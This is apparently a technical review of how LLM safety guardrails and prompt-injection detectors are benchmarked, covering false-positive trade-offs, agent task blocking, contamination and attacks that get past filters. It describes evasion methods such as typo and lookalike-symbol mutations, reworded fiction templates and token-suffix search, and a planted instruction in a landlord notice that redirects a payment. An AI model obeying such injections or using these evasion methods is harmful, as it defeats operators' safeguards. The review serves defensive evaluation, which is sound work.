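| Lakera Guard | Specialised | 89.6% | 20.3% | 0.21 s |
| Llama Guard 4 | Specialised | 70.4% | 2.0% | 0.29 s |

Part of the fivefold gap in typical delay between general models and specialised filters comes from how Waibl and colleagues measured it. They timed hosted systems over the internet from one server in the United States, but ran some filters on their own GPU, with no network delay. Among hosted systems alone, the specialised filters were about three times as fast as the general models.

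Qwen3Guard's lead depends on the benchmark counting its "controversial" label as harmful. Without this stricter setting, its detection rate would have been 82.3%. The setting produced no false positives because the benchmark contains only clearly harmless and clearly harmful requests. With borderline requests, it might produce many.

On jailbreaks, the general models had higher median detection than the specialised detectors on three of the four datasets. They also had a lower median false-positive rate on harmless requests written in an attack format (14.2% versus 50.4%). Lakera Guard had the highest detection rate, 95.3%, but its false-positive rate was 81.9%, so an operator who labels such requests by intent could hardly use it.

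Two dedicated prompt injection detectors caught far more injections than the best general model, which detected 69.2%. Lakera Guard detected 95.6% with 14.4% false positives, and PIGuard detected 92.1% with 0.3% false positives. Most of the gap came from one of the two datasets, on which PIGuard caught 85.2% and no general model caught more than 50.0%. That dataset mixes English and German, and its injections often do little harm, so a general model told to look for harm could miss them. On the other dataset, PIGuard caught 99.0% and GPT-5.2 caught 96.0%.

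### Choosing among systems that are each better at something

One guardrail dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The Pareto frontier is the set of guardrails that no other guardrail dominates. The table shows eight of the 19 systems that BELLS-O tested on jailbreaks. Delay and cost are averages that also include the two prompt-injection datasets.

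| Guardrail | Detection | False positives | Average delay | Cost per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | 95.3% | 81.9% | 0.21 s | free tier |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.5% | 15.9% | 1.25 s | $1.049 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.9% | 15.6% | 2.28 s | $1.143 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 84.6% | 14.1% | 0.66 s | $0.097 |
| GPT-5-mini | 81.5% | 7.6% | 0.95 s | $0.105 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.7% | 14.4% | 2.03 s | $1.249 |
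| PIGuard | 72.7% | 58.5% | 0.21 s | $0.066 |
| Ministral 14B | 68.3% | 9.7% | 0.52 s | $0.077 |

GPT-5-mini is better than Claude Sonnet 4.6 in every column. Grok 4.1 Fast detects more and answers sooner than GPT-5-mini, but it wrongly flags almost twice as many harmless prompts.

Small differences and scoring rules can decide which systems are on the frontier. GPT-5.2 beats Gemini 2.5 Flash on detection, delay and cost, so Gemini is on the frontier only because its false-positive rate is 0.3 points lower. Both false-positive rates are uncertain by about two points, so chance could explain the difference. Waibl and colleagues also counted stops by Anthropic's classifier as verdicts by Claude. Without those stops, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have a false-positive rate of 3.5%, the lowest in the table, and would be on the frontier.

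The frontier also excludes at most three of the 19 systems, because with four measures nearly every system is best at some combination. Even a filter that blocks everything is on the frontier, since nothing detects more, runs faster or costs less. Waibl and colleagues therefore use the term "deployable frontier" for the systems whose trade-offs would be acceptable at scale, and they place no specialised detector on it for jailbreaks.

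If an operator requires a check to take at most 0.7 seconds, cost at most ten cents per 1,000 requests and wrongly flag at most 15% of these prompts, only Grok 4.1 Fast and Ministral 14B qualify. Grok's detection rate is 16 points higher, but only Ministral meets a false-positive limit of 10%. xAI has since retired Grok 4.1 Fast from its service, so it may not remain an option.

### The case for and against a single score

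The predecessor of BELLS-O ranked guardrails by one number. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, treated the detection of misuse as one general ability and therefore wanted one measure of it. Their published scores fit this formula, where D₁ and D₂ are the detection rates for plain harmful requests and jailbreaks, and F is the false-positive rate:

score = ½ × (D₁ + D₂)/2 + ½ × (1 − F).

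A single score gives a clear ranking and prevents vendors from advertising only the measure on which their product does best. If an operator knows what each error costs, adding up those costs is the right way to decide.

Operators differ in how much a missed attack or a wrongful block harms them. DeepSeek V3 and NVIDIA's NeMo had similar scores, 0.839 and 0.820, but NeMo caught about 83% of attacks with 18.9% false positives, while DeepSeek caught about 68% with 0.7%. In a million requests with 1,000 attacks, half of them jailbreaks, NeMo would stop about 144 more attacks than DeepSeek but wrongly block about 182,000 more harmless requests. NeMo would be the better choice only for an operator harmed more by one missed attack than by about 1,260 wrongful blocks.

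The formula also gives 0.5 to a filter that blocks everything and to one that blocks nothing. ProtectAI's LLM Guard scored 0.700 although it caught almost none of the plainly harmful requests. (The ranking table seems to have the headings for D₁ and D₂ swapped, since the paper's results by type of harm show that the plain requests were the ones LLM Guard missed.) The score doesn't include delay or cost. CircleGuardBench, another benchmark, includes speed in its composite, but Waibl and colleagues object that operators can't tell from a composite which guardrail to choose within their own limit on delay. Operators can build their own composite only if a benchmark publishes the separate measures, because these can't be recovered from a composite.

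The 2025 and 2026 studies also reached different conclusions about general models. Mariaccia and colleagues found that asking a leading general model whether a request was harmful worked better than any of the specialised systems they ranked. They concluded that detecting a wide range of misuse requires general ability, and called this a "bitter lesson", after the argument that general methods with more computing power tend to beat specialised ones.

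BELLS-O supports that conclusion only for jailbreaks. Much of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of systems and tasks. The 2025 ranking tested jailbreak detectors such as Prompt Guard and LLM Guard on plain harmful requests, which they weren't built to catch. BELLS-O ran most specialised systems only on their main task and added newer content filters such as Qwen3Guard. Llama Guard 4 did worse than most general models in both studies.

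Among the general models, more capability mainly reduced false positives. Waibl and colleagues compared six pairs of related models on jailbreaks, and the newer or larger model had a lower false-positive rate in five pairs, but in three of those five it also caught fewer attacks. The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy on plain requests rose from 74.5% to 84.5% with a longer prompt, although the shortest prompt worked best for two of the other three models tested.

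### How false alarms add up

A low false-positive rate per check can still interrupt many tasks. If a guardrail wrongly flags a harmless text with probability f, it passes that text with probability 1 − f. A task that needs n checks gets through all of them with probability (1 − f)ⁿ, provided the errors are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm is therefore

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

| False positives per check | 5 checks | 20 checks | 50 checks |
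|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 22.6% | 64.2% | 92.3% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 18.2% | 39.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 4.9% |

A guardrail that wrongly flags 1% of texts might be tolerable for a chatbot that checks each message once, but it would interrupt about 39% of tasks with 50 checks. To keep interruptions to 1% of such tasks, it could wrongly flag only about one text in 5,000.

In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) measured the effect on 339 harmless tool outputs from 97 AgentDojo tasks, about 3.5 per task. A task counts as blocked if the detector flags any of its outputs.

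| Detector | Outputs flagged | Tasks blocked, by the formula | Tasks blocked, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI, version 2 | 30.1% | 71.4% | 69.1% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 70.5% | 59.8% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 31.9% | 73.9% | 53.6% |

PIGuard flagged only 0.3% of the harmless inputs in BELLS-O's prompt-injection test. Its false-positive rate on tool outputs was about a hundred times higher, so the rate on prompts did not predict how it would behave inside an agent.

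The formula's estimate is close for ProtectAI but too high for the other two, by 20 points for Prompt Guard 1. Some of the error comes from using the average number of outputs per task. If half of all tasks had one output and half had six, a detector that flagged 30% of outputs independently would block 59% of tasks. Putting the average of 3.5 into the formula gives 71%.

Prompt Guard 1 flagged the most outputs but blocked the fewest tasks. All three detectors checked the same tasks, so uneven task lengths can't explain the differences between them. Prompt Guard 1's false alarms must have been more concentrated in certain tasks. Such clustering is expected, since one task often calls the same tool several times and gets similar text back. Another false alarm in an already blocked task doesn't increase the number of blocked tasks. In the extreme case, where every task has the same number of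 outputs and a detector flags either all or none of a task's outputs, the share of tasks blocked equals the share of outputs flagged.

Clustered false alarms affect fewer users, but they are worse for those users. When the alarms depend on the tool's text, the same request fails every time, whereas a user blocked at random could try again and would probably succeed.

A detector that raises no false alarms on a small test can still interrupt many long tasks. In Liu's study, a Horizon-Labs detector flagged none of the 339 outputs. Its true false-alarm rate could still be about 0.9%, which would interrupt about 36% of tasks with 50 independent checks.

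### Tasks finished with and without a guardrail

The formula counts interruptions, but an agent may find another way to finish, or fail for reasons unrelated to the guardrail. A tester can measure the guardrail's effect by running the same harmless tasks with and without it. *FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) reports this comparison for three agents. Its guardrail, also called FORK, checks each tool call and reply, and can run on different language models. The table shows the share of AgentDojo tasks each agent completed with no attacker present.

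| Guardrail | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.6-Sol | Qwen3-Next-80B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.6% | 86.6% | 85.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 86.0% | 86.0% | 82.3% |
| TS-Guard | 78.4% | 76.3% | 77.3% |
| FORK, run on Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.6% | 84.5% | 80.1% |
| FORK, run on Qwen3-32B | 75.3% | 76.0% | 76.3% |

AgentDojo has 97 user tasks, so a gap of one or two points is only one or two tasks. TS-Guard's losses are much larger, at 8 to 10 points, and similar for all three agents, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. FORK used the same written rules on both language models, yet the Claude agent's results differed by 12 points depending on the model.

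The number of attempts also affects the result. On FORK-World, the researchers' own benchmark, TS-Guard lowered the Claude agent's score by only 1.4 points, and FORK on Qwen3-32B lowered it by 0.3. FORK-World takes most of its scenarios from AgentDojo, but it gives the agent five attempts and counts the task as complete if any attempt succeeds. An agent that finishes half of its attempts would score about 97%. Most users won't repeat a task five times, so the single-attempt figures are more relevant.

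A guardrail can also help users finish tasks by stopping attacks that would derail the agent. On FORK-World, running FORK on Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered Qwen3-Next-80B's completion rate from 81.8% to 80.1% without an attacker, but raised it from 73.8% to 86.1% with one. By these figures, the guardrail would increase overall task completion only if attackers targeted more than about 12% of sessions. It also prevents the harm those attacks would cause, which may be reason enough to use it.

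*AgentGuard* (2026) reports individual runs as well as totals. Reviewers compared 300 runs of a coding agent with its behaviour without the guardrail. The guardrail made 129 runs safer, 100 of them without leaving any harmless work unfinished. In all, 55 runs left harmless work unfinished, and 26 of those were no safer. According to the paper, the main remaining problem is that agents give up after a block when they could safely have continued.

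### Recovering from a block

Whether an agent continues a task after a guardrail rejects an action depends partly on the rejection message. In an example from Man and colleagues, a user asks an agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment, but the notice also contains a planted instruction to change the recipient. The agent proposes a payment with the new amount and the wrong recipient, and the guardrail rightly rejects it. If the message is a fixed refusal, the agent abandons the task. If it includes the reason, that the user asked to change the amount but not the recipient, the agent can correct the payment.

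In the tests of this effect, Qwen3-Next-80B was the agent and every run included an attacker. Among attempts with at least one rejection, the recovery rate is the share in which the agent still finished the user's task.

| Version of the guardrail | Recovery rate | User's task completed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rules, fixed refusal | 38.5% | 64.0% | 22.8% |
| Learned rules, fixed refusal | 58.1% | 60.1% | 22.6% |
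| Learned rules, learned explanations | 79.2% | 86.1% | 22.1% |

The last two versions use the same blocking rules and differ only in the message, so the better explanations account for the gains of 21 points in recovery and 26 points in completed tasks. They also reduced the agent's tool calls per completed task from 25.8 to 19.0.

The recovery rate can be misleading when reported alone. It rose by almost 20 points between the first two versions, while the share of completed tasks fell. The rate covers only attempts in which the guardrail rejected something, so changing the rules changes which attempts count. It also includes correct rejections, like the one in the rent example. To measure how well users recover from wrongful blocks, a benchmark should calculate the rate separately for runs without an attacker.

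Explanations can also help an attacker who reads them. In one test, the guardrail was Qwen3-32B, which had not learned to write explanations safely. When its explanations replaced a fixed refusal, attack success rose from 30.3% to 39.3%, while the share of users' tasks completed under attack rose only from 58.6% to 60.1%. A benchmark should therefore measure task completion and attack success in the same test.

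The harm from false alarms depends heavily on how often agents recover and finish the interrupted task. If 39.5% of tasks are interrupted, a recovery rate of 38.5% would leave about 24% of all tasks unfinished, while a rate of 79.2% would leave about 8%. However, retries take time, and an agent could keep revising a blocked action indefinitely. *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, returns the reason for each block and allows a fixed number of retries. The time those retries take should count as part of the guardrail's delay.

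If a guardrail blocks a payment the agent has proposed, the agent can correct it, but it can't rewrite what a tool returns. In one of Liu's examples, PIGuard gave its highest possible score to a harmless message confirming a password change. The password had already changed, and repeating the call would return the same message. If the system discards flagged outputs, the agent can't tell whether the change worked, and the user may need a person to resolve the problem.

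## Whether scores hold on unseen attacks and against attackers who adapt

PIGuard's false-positive rate was about a hundred times higher on an agent's tool outputs than on the prompts in BELLS-O. Detection rates can change just as sharply between a benchmark and a product, for three reasons. The developer may have trained the guardrail on the benchmark's prompts or close copies of them (contamination). The product may receive text in a different form, such as database records instead of typed questions. And an attacker can study the guardrail and keep changing the attack until it gets through, while a benchmark's prompts stay the same.

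### A fall from 91% to 34%

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten downloadable guardrails on 1,445 prompts, of which 1,300 came from public collections such as JailbreakBench and 145 were new. Qwen3Guard-8B correctly classified 91.0% of the public prompts but only 33.8% of the new ones.

These figures measure accuracy, not detection rates. About 500 of the public prompts are harmless, compared with ten of the new ones, so a guardrail that passes nearly everything will score much better on the public set even if it catches the same share of attacks in both.

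Young also gives each guardrail's accuracy on all harmful prompts combined, which is enough to estimate the detection rates. The only unknown is how each guardrail judged the ten harmless new prompts, so the last two columns give ranges that cover every possibility.

| Guardrail | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Attacks detected, public | Attacks detected, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
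| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Llama Guard 3-8B caught about a fifth of the attacks in each set, so its 26-point drop in accuracy came almost entirely from the different mix of prompts in the two sets. Qwen3Guard's detection rate, however, fell by more than 50 points.

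That fall could be due to contamination, which Young accepts "cannot be definitively proven", or to the new prompts being harder. Most of the public prompts ask for something harmful outright, while many of the new ones give a professional reason, such as a research project or a company security test. That would make them harder even for a guardrail that had seen neither set. Together, the ten guardrails got 96.8% of their verdicts on the 28 business-themed prompts wrong.

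Some of the labels are also debatable. One new prompt asks which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, and many operators would want their assistant to answer it. The annotators agreed closely on the new prompts (a kappa of 0.89), but operators with different policies might still reject their labels.

To separate the effect of contamination from that of difficulty, a tester would need new prompts that match the public ones in subject, style and directness. If a guardrail did much worse on the new prompts, greater difficulty would be an unlikely explanation.

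A guardrail's score on new prompts is a better guide than the gap between its scores on public and new prompts. Young proposes judging guardrails mainly by that gap, as a measure of how well they generalise, but a guardrail that does equally badly on both sets has no gap. Granite Guardian 3.2-5B had the smallest gap, 6.5 points, and was right only about half the time on either set. Granite Guardian 3.3-8B had a gap of 37.9 points, yet it did far better on the public prompts and about as well on the new ones, where the margin of error was about eight points.

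### Altered spelling and a reworded attack

Changing the form of known prompts avoids some of these problems because the request stays the same. In *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, Bassani and Sanchez (2025) altered 100 harmful prompts in many ways and ran them through 15 models, 13 of them dedicated guardrails. They made most of the same changes to 100 harmless prompts as a control. A guardrail that can process the altered text should still pass the harmless prompts, but one that reacts to the alteration will flag both kinds.

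The table shows two of the guardrails. Each pair of figures gives the share of harmful prompts detected and the share of harmless prompts flagged.

| Form of the prompt | Granite Guardian 3-2B | Llama Guard 3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 99% / 3% | 99% / 0% |
| One typing error per keyword | 100% / 62% | 87% / 2% |
| Lookalike symbols for letters | 100% / 99% | 90% / 21% |
| A simple code | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% |
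| A published fiction template | 100% / 100% | 85% / 9% |
| The same template, reworded | 7% / not reported | 37% / not reported |

Granite Guardian detected almost all of the altered harmful prompts until the template was reworded, but its results on harmless prompts show that it was mostly reacting to the unusual form. One guardrail blocked all coded text and the other passed all of it, so neither could tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

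Bassani and Sanchez reworded the fiction template because they suspected that some developers had trained on the published version. Granite Guardian's detection rate then fell from 100% to 7%. The new wording was evidently harder in general, since 14 of the 15 models missed more requests, including Llama Guard 3-8B, whose developer hadn't reported training it on such attacks. The fall is therefore weaker evidence of contamination than it looks. The stronger evidence is that Granite Guardian flagged every harmless request placed in the original template, as training on that template would cause it to do.

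Rewording a known attack is still an easy way to check for contamination. It works best if the tester puts harmless requests into both the original and reworded versions and includes some guardrails whose training ended before the attack became public.

### Fifteen detectors on an agent's tool outputs

Liu's study of blocked agent tasks also compared the detection rates of fifteen prompt-injection detectors on three benchmarks. AgentDojo simulates an assistant that handles email, travel and banking. τ-bench simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. BIPIA plants injections in emails, tables and answers to coding questions.

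Both agent benchmarks come with the correct tool calls for each task. Liu ran those calls without a language model, first on clean data and then with attacks placed in the simulated data, and compared the outputs. Any output that differed from its clean copy contained an injection. Searching for the attack's text would have missed some injections, because AgentDojo inserts line breaks into long passages. The comparison also needs no judge, whose errors could end up in the labels.

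τ-bench has no built-in injections. Liu added them to product names, which an outside seller might control in a real shop, using attacks from a separate collection called InjecAgent.

For each benchmark, Liu set every detector's threshold to flag 1% of the harmless texts. This slightly overstates the detectors' performance, because an operator has to choose a threshold before seeing the traffic. The table shows the share of injections caught by six of the detectors and by a general language model prompted as a judge.

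| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.5% | 73.8% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B as judge | 8.3% | 55.3% | 78.3% |

PIGuard ranked first on BIPIA and thirteenth on AgentDojo. The strict limit on false positives explains part of the drop. At its default threshold, it caught nearly three quarters of the AgentDojo injections but also flagged 20% of the harmless outputs.

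Liu compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, a standard statistic that has nothing to do with τ-bench. It takes every possible pair of detectors and checks whether two benchmarks put them in the same order:

Kendall's τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs.

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. For the fifteen detectors, τ between BIPIA and AgentDojo was 0.01. This corresponds to 53 of the 105 pairs of detectors having the same order on both benchmarks and 52 having the opposite order, so results on one benchmark predicted the better detector on the other about as well as chance.

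The two agent benchmarks agreed somewhat more (0.28), as did BIPIA and τ-bench (0.31), with about two thirds of pairs in the same order. None of these values differs significantly from zero, but with only fifteen detectors, the test could easily miss a moderate correlation.

The detectors' ranking by false-positive rate was more consistent. Kendall's τ between the two agent benchmarks was 0.67, so a detector that flagged more harmless outputs than another on one benchmark usually did so on the other. The rates themselves still varied between benchmarks. The second version of ProtectAI's detector flagged 30.1% of harmless outputs on AgentDojo and 66.9% on τ-bench, while Prompt Guard 1 flagged 31.9% and 4.8%. An operator who needs the rate for their own product can measure it by replaying the product's recorded tool calls, which takes little effort and requires no attacks.

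### What the training data explains

Liu searched PIGuard's published training data for text from the benchmarks and found 1,116 BIPIA inputs. These included 71 of the 125 attacks in BIPIA's training half and none from its test half, so PIGuard's result on the test half is legitimate by the usual standard. When Liu added the training half to the test, PIGuard's detection rate rose only slightly, from 95.1% to 97.9%, so memorised attacks explain little of the score.

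Familiarity with the form of the inputs probably helped PIGuard. The same generator produced both halves of BIPIA, and both use the same kinds of emails, tables and code. Separating the attacks into two halves doesn't remove that advantage, just as new prompts from a familiar language model can still contain that model's recognizable patterns.

A second comparison supports this. PIGuard's training data included 53 of the 62 InjecAgent attacks, but as short prompts rather than inside tool outputs. On τ-bench, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing those 53 attacks and 55.8% of those containing the other nine. Training on the wording gave it no visible advantage when the surrounding text was unfamiliar, though nine attacks are too few to rule out a modest one.

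Horizon-Labs, which did best on both agent benchmarks, had trained its detector on injections planted in documents and tool responses. Liu searched five of its training sources for exact copies of text from any of the benchmarks' attacks and found none, but this search could have missed paraphrases.

Liu concludes from these results that detectors work on inputs that resemble their training data. This explanation fits PIGuard and Horizon-Labs well, but Sheltron and Prompt Guard 2 less well. Sheltron's developers also trained it on agent inputs, but it caught only 20.1% of AgentDojo's injections. Prompt Guard 2 caught 69.4%, although Meta doesn't report training it on such inputs. Similar training data helps, but it doesn't replace testing a detector on the operator's own tool outputs.

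### Attackers who adapt

Liu's study used only attacks that were written before the test and not adjusted to the detectors, so Liu treats the detection rates as upper limits. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve defences and broke most of them more than 90% of the time. Attack success against most of the twelve had previously been reported as near zero.

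Bassani and Sanchez ran one adaptive attack, using an automated search against each guardrail. Adding a single token (a word or part of a word) got 44.5% of the harmful prompts past a guardrail on average, with rates ranging from 8% to 97% across guardrails. With four tokens, the rate was at least 81% for every guardrail. The search needed access to the guardrail's internal values, which anyone can get for a downloadable guardrail but not for a hosted one. Bassani and Sanchez didn't check whether the altered prompts would have drawn a harmful answer from a model behind the guardrail.

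A test described as adaptive is not necessarily demanding. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) presents a defence that first compares each prompt with known jailbreaks and then applies further checks. Its developers began with 1,440 jailbreaks, of which 4.9% succeeded against the full system. They then had a language model reword each prompt until it no longer resembled the known jailbreaks, for up to 20 rounds.

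| | Original jailbreaks | Reworded jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the comparison with known jailbreaks | not reported | 16.1% |
| Passed the input checks | 6.9% | 3.3% |
| Succeeded against the model | 4.9% | 1.4% |

The reworded prompts did worse, possibly because the rewording removed what had made the originals work. A real attacker would notice this and go back to the originals, and so would succeed at least 4.9% of the time. The test attacker tried only to get past the first check and stopped as soon as a prompt did. In a stronger test, the attacker would have kept rewording until the model gave a harmful answer or the attempts ran out.

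The result of an adaptive test depends on the attacker as much as on the guardrail. A report of such a test should therefore state what the attacker knew about the defence, what feedback each attempt returned, how many attempts the attacker had and what counted as success.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can usually try again. The formula for false alarms over many checks also applies here. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

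1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

An attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Reducing that chance to 5% would require a success rate of about 0.05% per attempt.

Real attack attempts aren't independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports how Anthropic's model performed against prompt injections after different numbers of attempts in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan.

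| Attempts | Measured attack success | Predicted from one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.2% |

The formula is fairly accurate for ten attempts and far too pessimistic for 100. It applies the average success rate to every target, but some targets are much harder to break than others. Suppose an attacker had a 7.5% chance per attempt against 63% of the targets and no chance against the rest. Attack success would then be 4.7% after one attempt, about 34% after ten and 63% after 100, almost exactly as measured. Other mixtures would fit too, so this doesn't show that 37% of the targets are unbreakable. But because targets can vary this much, testers have to measure success at large numbers of attempts and can't calculate it from the success rate on a single attempt.

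Attackers also differ in how often they succeed. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports on a competition, held from 16 to 27 November 2026, in which 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to AI models. Of those messages, 2.8% broke the model's rules, but only 1,179 people, about 26%, succeeded at least once. If everyone had sent the average of about 1,260 messages, each with a 2.8% chance of success, practically everyone would have succeeded. Some people probably sent few messages, and some were much better at breaking the rules than others.

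How well a guardrail scores depends on how many attempts the test allows. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 gives an attack success rate of 17.8% for a single attempt in one setting without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the rate rose to 78.6%. Safeguards reduced that to 57.1%, which is still more than half. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed even without safeguards, so the setting mattered more than the safeguards did.

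Success rates reported for "100 attempts" can also measure different things. In a test of its browser extension, Anthropic reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time with no safeguards, 7.6% with its old safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. The attacker had 100 attempts in each environment, but Anthropic calculated the rate as a share of all the attacks the model encountered. The 1.4% is therefore not the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds, and it isn't comparable with the 63% in Gray Swan's benchmark.

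Operators can limit an attacker's attempts by suspending flagged accounts. If each attempt succeeds with probability s and triggers a flag with probability f, the chance of success before the first flag is s/(s + f). With a success rate of 1% and a flag rate of 95%, an attacker suspended at the first flag succeeds only about 1% of the time, however many attempts they planned. But the attacker may open new accounts, and the same rule would lock out every legitimate user whose request triggers a false alarm. A test should apply the operator's actual suspension rule, because the result without it could be far too pessimistic.

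### What the NIST proof shows

In June 2026, NIST announced that its scientist Apostol Vassilev had proved mathematically that no fixed set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The theorem, published in *IEEE Security & Privacy*, is narrower than the announcement claims. If the broader claim were proved, no benchmark score could justify calling a guardrail complete.

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem about the shortest program that can print a given text. That program is very short if the text is a million identical letters, but about as long as the text if the text has no pattern.

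The proof uses statements of the form "every program that prints this prompt is longer than n", where the prompt is one that a policy blocks. Only finitely many programs have length n or less, and each prints at most one prompt. The policy blocks infinitely many prompts, so the statement is true of infinitely many of them.

Suppose a checker could verify one of these statements for a very large n. A program could then search all blocked prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepted one, and print that prompt. The program would be short, because its only variable part is n, which takes about log₂ n bits to write down. A program much shorter than n bits would therefore print a prompt that supposedly no program that short can print. This is a contradiction, so the checker can't verify any of these statements when n is large, even though many of them are true.

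The checker can't verify the length of a program. The theorem doesn't show that the guardrail fails to recognise the prompt as harmful, and the policy already blocks the prompts used in the proof. The theorem also applies to a guardrail that blocks every prompt, which no prompt can evade. Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy therefore doesn't follow from the theorem.

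Vassilev gives a second version for real systems, which accept prompts only up to a maximum length. This makes the number of possible prompts finite, so a complete list of correct verdicts exists in principle, but it would be far too long for anyone to write.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) proves a limit that bears more directly on guardrails, although it concerns computer programs and not prompts. In its setting, a gatekeeper reads a program and must decide whether it will ever perform a forbidden action. The program might search for the solution to a puzzle and perform the action only if it finds one. Such a program is safe exactly when the puzzle has no solution, and no general method can prove this for every unsolvable puzzle. The gatekeeper can confirm any violation by running the program until it happens, but no set of checkable rules can approve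 every safe program without also approving an unsafe one.

This theorem allows a gatekeeper that blocks every unsafe program by rejecting everything, but not one that also accepts every safe program. A test of policy enforcement likewise measures both what is blocked and what is accepted. But the theorem applies to the worst case. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that the difficult cases were "adversarial rather than typical". A time limit also makes every program checkable, though some must run for nearly the whole limit.

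Neither proof shows how often attacks succeed or how much effort an attacker needs. NIST advises searching constantly for new attacks, updating the guardrails against them, and preparing to limit the damage when one succeeds. The aim is to make new attacks require more resources than attackers have. The measured results against adaptive attackers support this advice better than the theorem does.

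### What a fixed test can still do

An operator can reject a guardrail that misses a large share of well-known attacks without running an adaptive test. Bassani and Sanchez note that their own prompts can reveal weaknesses but can't establish that a guardrail is robust. Many attackers also copy published prompts, so catching known attacks has some value even if a determined attacker could get around the guardrail.

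A fixed test is also the best way to compare two versions of a guardrail, since both receive the same prompts. In an adaptive test, the attackers may have improved between the two versions, or different people may have taken part. A developer can run the fixed test after every change and save the slower adaptive test for versions that pass.

In a fixed test, the harmless prompts stay useful longer than the attacks. Ordinary users don't try to get blocked, so, as Liu notes, false-positive results don't depend on the attacker. These results can still go out of date if users bring new subjects, the product gains new tools, or developers train on the harmless prompts.

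### Keeping a test useful

Benchmark builders have several ways to slow the decline of a test's value, and each leaves a different gap.

| Practice | What it helps with | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the prompts private | Contamination | Outsiders can't check the labels |
| Publish the prompts and freeze them | Checking and repeating results | Developers can train on them |
| Replace prompts regularly | Contamination and new kinds of attack | Old and new scores aren't comparable |
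| Hire outside attackers | Adaptation | Results depend on skill and budget |

Gray Swan keeps its benchmark prompts private so that they stay out of training data. This works less well for hosted guardrails, because the tester has to send the prompts to the vendor's servers, where the vendor could record them. Even a fully private test becomes less reliable if a developer can use it often. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a guardrail on the same 500 independent attacks, and each version has a true detection rate of 90%. If the versions' errors are unrelated, the best of the 20 will score about 92.5% on average, by luck. Whoever runs a private test should therefore limit submissions and report how many each developer made.

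Freezing a public set, as Shire and Kim did with PIDS-Bench, lets anyone repeat a result and find mistakes in the labels. Release dates also help rule out contamination. Liu included a Llama model as a judge because its training data ended in December 2023, six months before AgentDojo came out, so its 55.3% detection rate there can't be the result of memorising the benchmark.

The reason to replace a benchmark's prompts regularly is that new attacks appear quickly. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a guardrail that the security company Sangfor deployed on 30 March 2026. By the end of June, monitoring had found threats getting past it. The developers selected six, three of them new jailbreak techniques and three harmful subjects that the guardrail didn't cover, and retrained it for each in turn. A benchmark frozen in March could have missed all six. When a benchmark builder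 replaces the prompts, running the same guardrails on the old and new sets shows how much of any change in scores comes from the prompts.

Outside attackers may have ideas that a developer's own staff don't. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for AI developers, says third-party assessments can add "robust methodological independence" and supplement a developer's expertise. The results of these assessments are hard to interpret without knowing how much effort the attackers made. If two people find no successful attacks in an afternoon, that is weak evidence that a guardrail is robust, and much weaker than if 4,508 people find none in 5.7 million messages. The report should also include whether the developer could patch the guardrail during the test.

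Commercial interests deserve a mention next to any score. Datta, Rajasekar and the Unit 42 researchers all work for companies that sell AI security products. Gray Swan doesn't have to favour one vendor, but it uses *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* to offer paid evaluations to the same kind of developers that its public tracker scores. This doesn't show that the results are wrong, but the people who choose the prompts, the thresholds and which results to publish may have something to gain.

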